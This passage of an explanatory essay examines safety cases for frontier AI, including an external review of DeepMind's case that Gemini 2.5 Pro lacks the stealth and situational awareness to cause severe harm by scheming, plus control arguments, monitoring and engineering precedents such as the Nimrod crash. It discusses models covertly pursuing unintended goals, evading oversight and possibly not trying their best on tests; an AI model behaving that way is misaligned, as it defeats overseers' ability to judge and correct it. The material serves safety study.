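A whole case has many more components, so each would need to be even closer to certain.

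Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, particularly for claims about the future. Nobody can rerun a year in which attackers have access to a new model the way an engineer can repeat a braking test 2,000 times. They consider it an open question whether any practical method could reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

They suggest two possible solutions. A developer could support the same claim with several different arguments, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. Or it could include the probability target in the top claim and argue for it directly, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method for combining confidence would not help here, because it still multiplies the confidence values when claims are independent and all of them are needed, which is how the team treated this fragment.

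The exercise was more useful for improving the case than for measuring it, because trying to put a number on a claim forced the team to ask what the claim depended on. The team recommends that developers use these techniques despite the difficulty, and show the results to executives in pictures more than in text, since the people who decide on deployment may have little technical background.

#### Which defeaters to tackle first

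A frontier developer may have a long list of defeaters and a release date. Barrett and colleagues propose ordering the list by four factors:

- how much the defeater could lower confidence in the top claim;
- how much it could damage the logical soundness of the argument;
- how likely it is that investigation will sustain it;
- how much work it will take to resolve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has two defeaters to investigate. The first, "the testers gave the model fewer tools than real attackers have", has a 40% chance of being right, would lower confidence by 20 percentage points if right, and would take two weeks to investigate. Its expected reduction in confidence is 8 points, or 4 points per week of work. The second, "the list of attack types is incomplete", has a 10% chance of being right, would lower confidence by 50 points if right, and would take ten weeks.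 Its expected reduction is 5 points, or half a point per week. On these figures, the developer should investigate the first defeater first.

Focusing on soundness might reverse the order. If the list of attack types is incomplete, the decomposition fails and the team may have to rebuild much of the argument, so it would be better to check the list early. The developer has to deal with both issues before the top claim is justified, whichever comes first. The ordering saves work when an early investigation leads to a system change that makes later questions irrelevant.

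#### When a model gains the ability

Barrett and colleagues chose an inability argument partly because they saw good inability cases as a near-term challenge. Such arguments hold only for a limited time, because a later model may be able to do what the current one cannot. OpenAI says it learned from the July 2026 incident that The Indian Express calls the "OpenAI-Hugging Face hack" (Hugging Face hosts many AI models) why it should not rely on sandboxing, or running a model in a restricted environment, alone to contain highly capable models. It now also monitors models during training, because it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. A company in this position needs a control argument, which makes claims about the safeguards. The blocks and defeaters of Assurance 2.0 would work the same way, but the company could no longer use evidence that the model fails at cyber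 tasks.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of several models and a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They applied the safety case to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm even if it had such goals, and did not try to show that it had none.

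The argument rests on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without the people overseeing the model noticing. Situational awareness is the model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Let H stand for "a misaligned model could cause severe harm", T for "it has stealth at the level of the most skilled humans" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then

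H ⊃ (T ∧ A)

¬T ∨ ¬A

therefore ¬H

This argument is logically valid. If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the model cannot cause severe harm. The first premise is a theory about how harm happens, supported by published literature and DeepMind's own threat analysis. The second is a claim about this model, supported by tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports a review by six people from SaferAI, the Arcadia Impact taskforce and City St George's, University of London. Barrett led the team, which included Bloomfield. The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months between them. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests, and judged the case by the standards they would apply if it supported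 a real deployment decision.

#### What the top claim left open

The top claim is that a given model, in a given deployment, could not cause severe harm even if its goals were misaligned. The reviewers needed more information before they could assess it:

| Question | What DeepMind had published | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | A description of the models and tests, but no model of the deployed system | Tools, long-term memory and guardrails affect what a language model can do. |
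| What is severe harm? | In another paper, "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" | Without a threshold, nobody can say which events would make the claim false. |
| Where will it run? | "Internal deployment" | This could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. |
| How long does the case hold? | For immediate successors within four months | Some of the abilities involved also make a product more useful, so developers are working to increase them. |
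| Which decision does it support? | The model card cites the case, and a later DeepMind framework calls this approach to misalignment exploratory | A research exercise needs less evidence than a decision to deploy. |

DeepMind left severe harm undefined because it held that society, not the company, should decide which harms count. It considered a fatal car crash too small and human extinction clearly large enough, but left the cases in between open. The reviewers replied that society has not decided, so the developer must at least say which harms its case covers. To continue their review, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

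The wording of the claim also varied. DeepMind wrote that the model "could not" cause severe harm in its diagram and that it was "almost certainly incapable" of doing so in the abstract, and often limited the claim to harm through scheming in the text. After DeepMind clarified its intentions, the reviewers understood the broader claim to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But an argument that depends on oversight is partly a control argument. Some reviewers had noticed this confusion on first reading but did not have time to pursue it.

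They also objected to the word "or" in the second premise, since CAE arguments normally need all their subclaims to be true. But needing only one of two subclaims to be true could make the case stronger. If somebody were 90% confident that the model lacked each ability, and the two judgements were independent, they could be 99% confident that it lacked at least one. However, the tests for both abilities assume that the model tried its best, and the reviewers found no proof that it had. If that assumption is wrong, both lines of evidence fail.

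#### Two counter-examples

The theory that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause harm depends on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind labelled its support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making this analogy.

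They looked for counter-examples and presented two, neither of which required stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems around the world and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

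Only the CrowdStrike outage clearly meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of their $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both events were accidents, and that its theory concerns a model pursuing its own goals. But the claim about humans under default oversight doesn't exclude accidents, so CrowdStrike comes close to refuting it as written, provided that the company's checks count as default oversight. Refuting the claim would leave the theory above it unsupported, though not disproved, until DeepMind found a better argument for the theory or narrowed the claim.

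The other half of the theory, that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, also had weaker support than DeepMind claimed. DeepMind cited two sources as "expert consensus" for it, but the reviewers thought these sources showed only that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

#### How far the tests supported the claims

Two of the reviewers then weighed the test evidence by asking whether the results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

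| Ability | Narrow claim | Support | Deployment claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. | Moderate | It lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. | Weak |
| Situational awareness | Current models do not reliably show the specific behaviours that the tests measure. | Moderate | They lack the basic awareness that matters in deployment. | Weak |

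DeepMind's argument needs claims about deployment, but the tests mainly support narrower claims about the tasks tested. This is close to the distinction between a measured claim and a useful claim. Changing the form of the argument can't close that gap. DeepMind would need tests that look more like real use, or a theory explaining why a model's failure on these tasks implies failure elsewhere.

The reviewers reported only verbal ratings. They thought the probabilities behind the confirmation measures were too subjective and the items of evidence too dependent on one another. Their main disagreements were about what the tests measured. The two people who did the weighing valued the exercise more than its outputs, and suggest doing it only if time permits. This may slightly understate the value of the outputs, since the weak support for the deployment claims is among the review's main findings.

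The reviewers did not calculate confidence in the top claim because Assurance 2.0 reserves that calculation for arguments that people have already judged sound, and this one still had open defeaters. DeepMind had raised some of these defeaters itself. It called them important but expected the case to hold for the near future, which the reviewers took to mean that DeepMind accepted the remaining risk.

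#### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, each attacking something the argument depends on. In the first, they argue that results on particular tasks cannot establish that a dangerous ability is absent, because the situational-awareness tests are narrow, the stealth tests overlap and the boundary of the system is undefined. Part of this objection would apply to almost any inability case for a current model. The reviewers hold that behavioural tests of a system nobody can see inside are never enough by themselves for a decision with such high stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby take the same position in their work on the dependability perspective.

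The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not specify who would oversee the model or how. The comparison with human employees is also doubtful, because AI systems work faster and at a larger scale, and many copies may share the same errors.

The third criticises DeepMind for examining only the product. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also expect evidence about the organisation and its development process. A test result describes one version of a model at one time, whereas evidence about the process helps show whether the next version will be as safe and whether anyone would notice if it weren't.

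#### What the review can establish

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft at the end. Some of the material they found missing may therefore exist inside the company. They say they could not tell whether the case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a research exercise. If it was research, many of their findings describe what DeepMind would have to add before using the case, rather than faults in what it set out to do. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

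It is also hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The reviewers say its structure helped them find important problems. But they had first read the case on their own, a week after learning the method, and between them had noted many of the concerns that the structured review later developed. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more. An experienced team might have found most of these problems with another method, or with none. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and also helped design and write the review, and Barrett led both this work and the cyber-misuse study, so the two applications are not independent tests of the method.

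Reviewers inside a company could answer some of the questions that this team had to leave open. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

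- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These could serve as subclaims in a safety case, but Assurance 2.0 would also require a statement of what they establish together and a side-claim that they are enough to establish it. The third, for instance, concerns only past use, so a conclusion about a future deployment would need a reason to expect the same behaviour there. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise to give outsiders the same access as employees.

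### The dispute over borrowing from safety engineering

Bloomfield and Rushby think AI developers should borrow much more from the engineering of aircraft and other critical systems. In their 2025 paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they worry that AI safety frameworks define the boundary of the system too narrowly, include too little about which risks are tolerable, and lack the theories needed to justify claims about behaviour. The DeepMind review found examples of all three problems.

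Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, agree that AI developers have left out important parts, but make a more basic criticism. The AI papers justify safety cases by their use in safety-critical industries, and that justification fails if developers leave out the techniques those industries use. Developers could still publish their evidence at deployment, but they would have no reason to call it a safety case.

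Feakins and colleagues think the largest omission is everything that happens before deployment. An aero engine is safe to fly because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests, such as bird-strike tests, are only part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer that trains a model, tests it and finds no dangerous ability has a much weaker argument, because it can say only that it looked for problems and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues want the case to cover the model from its design until its retirement, supported by a proper hazard analysis.

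They also criticise the way AI researchers build arguments. In the template that Barrett and colleagues used, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Assurance 2.0 rules this out by requiring a claim about what was measured, then a justified step from that claim to the useful one. They also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because a decision at one stage can affect the risks at another. OpenAI's September guidelines could be criticised for the same reason, since they bring safety cases into training, as the York researchers wanted, but only into the reinforcement-learning stage.

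Other AI safety researchers doubt that developers should put their effort into safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects", meaning that it makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that evaluators would need to confirm only one compelling case before "testing can stop". The York researchers reply that both criticisms apply to safety cases done badly. Safety engineers already call a document that merely approves what a company has decided "paper safety", and they continue testing and monitoring throughout a system's life.

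The DeepMind case gives some support to both sides. Because DeepMind wrote its argument as a tree of claims, outsiders could find the premise about human oversight and see how little supported it, which would have been harder with a collection of test results. But "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract became "could not" in the diagram. Greenblatt's worry seems reasonable if the format encourages people to turn a cautious claim into an unqualified one.

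The missing techniques may not work for frontier AI even if developers adopt them. Evidence about an engine's design is useful because engineers understand how each decision affects the engine. An AI developer can record every decision in a training run and still be unable to predict how the model will behave. OpenAI gives a similar reason for expecting its safety cases to be less rigorous than those in aviation. The record could still show that the developer looked for known problems and responded to warnings, but that supports a much weaker claim than an aircraft manufacturer can make. Feakins and colleagues establish that a safety case is incomplete without evidence from development, but they don't establish that adding this evidence would be enough.

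A lighter case would fix some of the problems that the reviewers found. A developer needs no confirmation measures or special software to define severe harm, describe the deployed system and say when the case expires. These details would be easy to add in any notation, and reviewers could then spend their time on the evidence. The theory connecting test results to deployment is difficult to develop, and a lighter format would make its absence harder to see without supplying it.

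The best argument for a lighter approach is the time a full review takes. One round of the DeepMind review took three months, and DeepMind meant its case to cover successor models for only four months. In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It cancelled the release because the model did worse on tests of deception and of staying within its instructions. At that pace, a full external review would fit between releases only if reviewers could reuse most of the previous one.

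Others conclude that the pace should change. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning, wrote in October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over", according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. In November, it said its new requirements were slowing its releases.

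## Whether people reviewing a case find its faults

Even in aviation, people have approved a safety case without reading it. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The Defence Secretary asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in October 2009.

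### The Nimrod safety case

Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that lacked automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave's executive summary traces the danger to design flaws that manufacturers introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The aircraft's safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to find them. It concluded that the aircraft was safe, and it cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

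The fatal hazard was on the list, as number H73, but nobody had assessed it properly. Three organisations could have noticed:

| Organisation | Role | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote the first two phases of the case | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Customer, and author of the third phase | Accepted the work without reading the reports carefully, then rated H73 "Tolerable" |
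| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated its safety case as paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that the ministry's staff signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the case, and few of them knew it existed.

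If BAE had entered each open hazard as a defeater in Assurance 2.0, the top claim would have stayed unsupported, and the customer could have seen that without reading the reports. But the Nimrod team later rated H73 "Tolerable", which in Assurance 2.0 would amount to accepting the hazard as a residual doubt. The software would then have stopped counting it against the top claim. Only an assessor who read the reasons for the rating could have objected, and QinetiQ was responsible for doing that.

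Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the services write them in-house with help from front-line crews. He also warned about diagrams, having seen GSN charts yards long. Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers behind GSN, had similarly warned that complex coloured diagrams in both GSN and CAE can make authors and readers overconfident. This is a risk for Assurance 2.0 too, since side-claims and defeaters make a diagram larger.

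### Fallacies in published safety cases

Even reviewers who read a case carefully may disagree about what is wrong with it. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported a small survey of real cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted any faulty reasoning, and then agreed on a final list.

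| Safety case | Material reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The total for the Swiss case is lower than reviewer A's count because the reviewers later decided that one of the three steps was valid.

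In the first case, the authors claimed to have direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of the four supporting statements were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, which has no bearing on whether the training would work. In the airspace case, the authors argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. In Assurance 2.0, the side-claim of a decomposition would have to cover those handovers. The requirement for deductive steps should also help with the training example, because a reviewer would have to ask whether the four statements entail the claim.

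The reviewers agreed less than the table suggests. In the first case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were repetitions of a single bad inference. Reviewer B marked every one, while reviewer A marked only the first few. Counting that inference once leaves 15 distinct faults. Reviewer A found 12 of them and reviewer B found 4, with only one in common. Each noticed two places where the wording was ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. An overlap of one is too small to estimate reliably how many faults both reviewers missed, but it gives little reason to think they found nearly all of them.

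Reviewer A had more training in logic and found a greater variety of fallacies, so some of the difference may come from skill. The survey is also limited because the researchers expected to find fallacies, two of the cases were preliminary, and nobody checked whether any of the faults made a system unsafe.

Greenwell and colleagues used the results and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 fallacies for safety arguments. Their original three categories required a reader to know what was wrong with an argument before looking up the fallacy, so they replaced the categories with eight headings, such as mathematical fallacies and omission of key evidence.

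The list leaves out deliberate deception, on the assumption that safety arguments don't contain it, and wishful thinking, because authors seldom write it down. Both contributed to the Nimrod failure. BAE concealed the number of open hazards, and the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" affected how carefully people worked. A reviewer who examined only the written argument, using this list or the rules of Assurance 2.0, could easily have missed both.

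### Studies of whether assurance cases help

NASA commissioned two reports on the evidence for assurance cases in general. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described 12 examples from different industries and reviewed methods of evaluating cases. In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), they examined the benefits that supporters claim, including more comprehensive assurance than conventional methods provide alone, clearer responsibility and more efficient certification.

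*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, University of York, 2020) points out that the 2017 findings come entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which people described their own experience. It concludes that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. It adds that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, so the poor evidence is no reason to prefer a rival method.

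Later surveys of practitioners have the same limitation. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed people who had worked on real assurance cases about how they judge confidence in them. The most common methods were peer review, defeaters and checklists. Practitioners therefore already use defeaters outside Assurance 2.0, but the interviews cannot show whether people who use them find more faults. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) is also a study of opinions.

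In 2020, NASA researcher Mallory Graydon proposed breaking the broad claims into testable hypotheses. Each would be that one form of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than an alternative does. For Assurance 2.0, one might be that regulators find more faults in a case with recorded defeaters than in an ordinary GSN case.

Habli and colleagues object that such a hypothesis omits the type of system and the setting, either of which could change the result. To control for them, a company would have to assure the same system twice, and few managers would pay for that. Habli and colleagues would rather compare rival theories of how a case changes what people do. One theory might be that writing the case leads engineers to discover gaps in their understanding, and another that it takes money and time away from testing. An observer on a real project could look for signs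 of each, such as design changes that began with a question about the argument, or tests that the team dropped to finish the case.

None of these studies compares Assurance 2.0 with another method. Controlled experiments of any kind are scarce, and the one that Graydon and Holloway found, with 31 master's students, was about a technique for calculating confidence. No published experiment appears to have compared how many faults two groups find when one reviews a case in Assurance 2.0 and the other reviews the same case in a different form. The external review of DeepMind's safety case found important problems but had no comparison group. An experiment on reviewing would be much cheaper than assuring a system twice, but it would need many reviewers. Greenwell and colleagues' two readers differed so much that a difference between small groups could arise by chance.

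### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the usual purpose of a safety case encourages bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and tend to interpret doubtful evidence in the system's favour. She proposed that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about military safety cases, which he called "self-fulfilling prophesies". He shared the view of Kelly and another York engineer, John McDermid, that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where work remains. Habli and colleagues think some criticism of safety cases rests on a false premise, such as the idea that developers write the cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias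 is a credible concern.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose having people argue both sides, using defeaters and counter-cases. The Nimrod shows why this could help. Somebody looking for evidence of safety would have found 30 years of flying, but a reviewer trying to establish that "leaking fuel can reach a hot pipe" would have looked for leaks and damaged pipes. That search would have turned up fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

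Leveson's approach is also incomplete without a positive argument. A reviewer who fails to show that a system is unsafe may have been unskilled, hurried or unlucky. To judge whether that failure is good evidence of safety, a regulator needs to see what the reviewer examined and why those checks were enough, which again requires an argument that others can challenge. Using both kinds of argument seems better than using either alone.

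This doesn't solve the problem of a developer who writes both the case and its objections. Such a developer can choose objections that already have good answers. Even an honest developer may do little better, because people rarely object to a belief that everyone around them shares. If the Nimrod team had used defeaters while still assuming the aircraft was safe, they might have written objections about minor hazards and resolved them all.

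Bringing in outside reviewers is not enough, as QinetiQ's example shows. They help only if they read the case, understand it and can refuse to approve it. In a 2013 speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave described a ministry culture that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, and praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room". Assurance 2.0 gives that person a place to record an objection and stops others from overlooking it, but it cannot protect that person's career or prevent a manager from accepting the objection as a residual doubt.

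Developers might use a language model as the awkward reviewer, since it has no career to protect. In 2025, Bloomfield took defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini had suggested for the HARDENS reactor project and used the ecologists' method to estimate how many had been missed. A list of about 40 gave an estimated total of about 70, which Bloomfield called "not meaningful". Bloomfield also found the exercise "somewhat addictive" and warned that it could replace people's own thinking.

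### Making understanding assessable

A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Language models weaken that inference. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) quotes a suggestion that software could generate the documents for existing certification processes. Companies are also releasing AI systems faster, which leaves less time to study each case.

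*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) responds to both problems. It develops Bloomfield's earlier ideas about understanding into a method with two main documents. One sets out the understanding that a decision relies on. In the other, the decision maker shows that they personally grasp it.

#### The Understanding Basis

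The first document, the Understanding Basis, consists of an Assurance 2.0 case, a description of the system and its surroundings, and four further analyses. The examples in the table apply these to the invented parcel robot.

| Analysis | What the developers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coherence | The argument is sound and its parts agree with each other. | The hazard analysis and the braking calculation assume the same top speed. |
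| Tethering | The argument rests on evidence from a trustworthy source. | The test log identifies the software version and the people who ran the trials. |
| Felicitous falsehoods | Any deliberate simplifications are true enough for this decision. | The calculation treats the brakes as reaching full strength at once. |
| External coherence | The case agrees with outside sources, or explains why it differs. | Accident reports about other delivery robots reveal no hazard that the case omits. |

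The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls a simplification of this kind a "felicitous falsehood". The braking example shows why somebody has to check such simplifications. The robot and a person walking towards it approach each other at 3 metres per second, and the calculation leaves only 0.15 metres to spare. If the gradual build-up of braking force has the same effect as a delay of more than 0.05 seconds, the robot will hit the person. The simplification makes the calculation easier to follow, but it may not be true enough to rely on.

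The method also includes questions about "pathological coherence", in which a case looks consistent because its authors left out awkward facts. For example, reviewers ask whether the argument works only because somebody drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

#### The Personal Understanding Statement

The decision maker then writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, which Bloomfield had already proposed, to accompany the sentencing statement. It is a small assurance case whose top claim, based on the first document, is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". Its four subclaims cover the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of another. If the last subclaim is false, it can invalidate the others, because a person may fully understand a decision that is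 the wrong one to consider.

For each subclaim, the decision maker has to demonstrate five abilities:

- **Reason:** trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
- **Explain:** retell the argument in their own words.
- **Predict:** say what would happen to the case if something changed, such as a piece of evidence becoming weaker.
- **Challenge:** produce plausible defeaters.
- **Revise:** say how the case would have to change to support the decision.

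Nobody can master every part of a large case, so a decision maker may rely on other people's understanding if the statement records where and why. A register lists everything the decision maker doesn't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. For example, the manager approving the parcel robot may not know how the timing-analysis tool works, and may need only its result. But the decision does depend on knowing why the bench trials covered every relevant condition. If the manager can't explain this, they must learn the answer, justify relying on somebody who knows it, or decline to decide.

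#### The two trials

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method for 12 weeks, with support from Barrett and Bloomfield. They played the experts who write the case and the person who must decide.

In the main trial, a fictional company, RobotCorp, builds robots that work beside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. The team hoped to reuse DeepMind's case that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming. That case covers use inside Google, under Google's oversight, and the external reviewers had interpreted "severe harm" as losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, so a loss a hundred times that size could still fall outside DeepMind's claim.

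The team could not overcome these objections, so it limited the agent to product development and added controls around it. It also replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to pay for better controls and more evidence. When the team compared the case with British government guidance on employees who become a security threat, it noticed that the case had omitted the risks that the AI might influence human employees or help an outsider gain access to the company's systems.

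The other trial was a stress test on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. The team only sketched an Understanding Basis for it. Because the book concerns a whole class of future systems, the analysis had to rely more on theories and indirect evidence than on measurements. The team found that the method still applied and identified parts of the argument with less support.

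Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is useful because the analyses changed the system and the decision as well as the document. The RobotCorp trial supports this, but the team did not compare the method with an ordinary Assurance 2.0 review, which might have led to the same changes. The team also did not carry out a full assessment. Little evidence supported the new controls, and the team did not analyse residual risk or confidence.

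The most important gap is that nobody took the tests of personal understanding, which the team devised for all four subclaims and all five abilities. It is therefore unknown whether the tests would distinguish people who understand a case from people who don't. The only related result is the team's own observation that preparing the statements made members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped write the case.

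Whether someone is justified in relying on other people's understanding may be the hardest part to assess in a large company. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The Nimrod team similarly relied on BAE and QinetiQ. A Personal Understanding Statement would have required the team's leader to explain why this reliance was reasonable. Asking QinetiQ whether anyone had read the reports would have exposed the problem. But someone willing to approve a safety case without reading it could also complete the statement without asking that question, so an independent person would have to set the tests and judge the answers.
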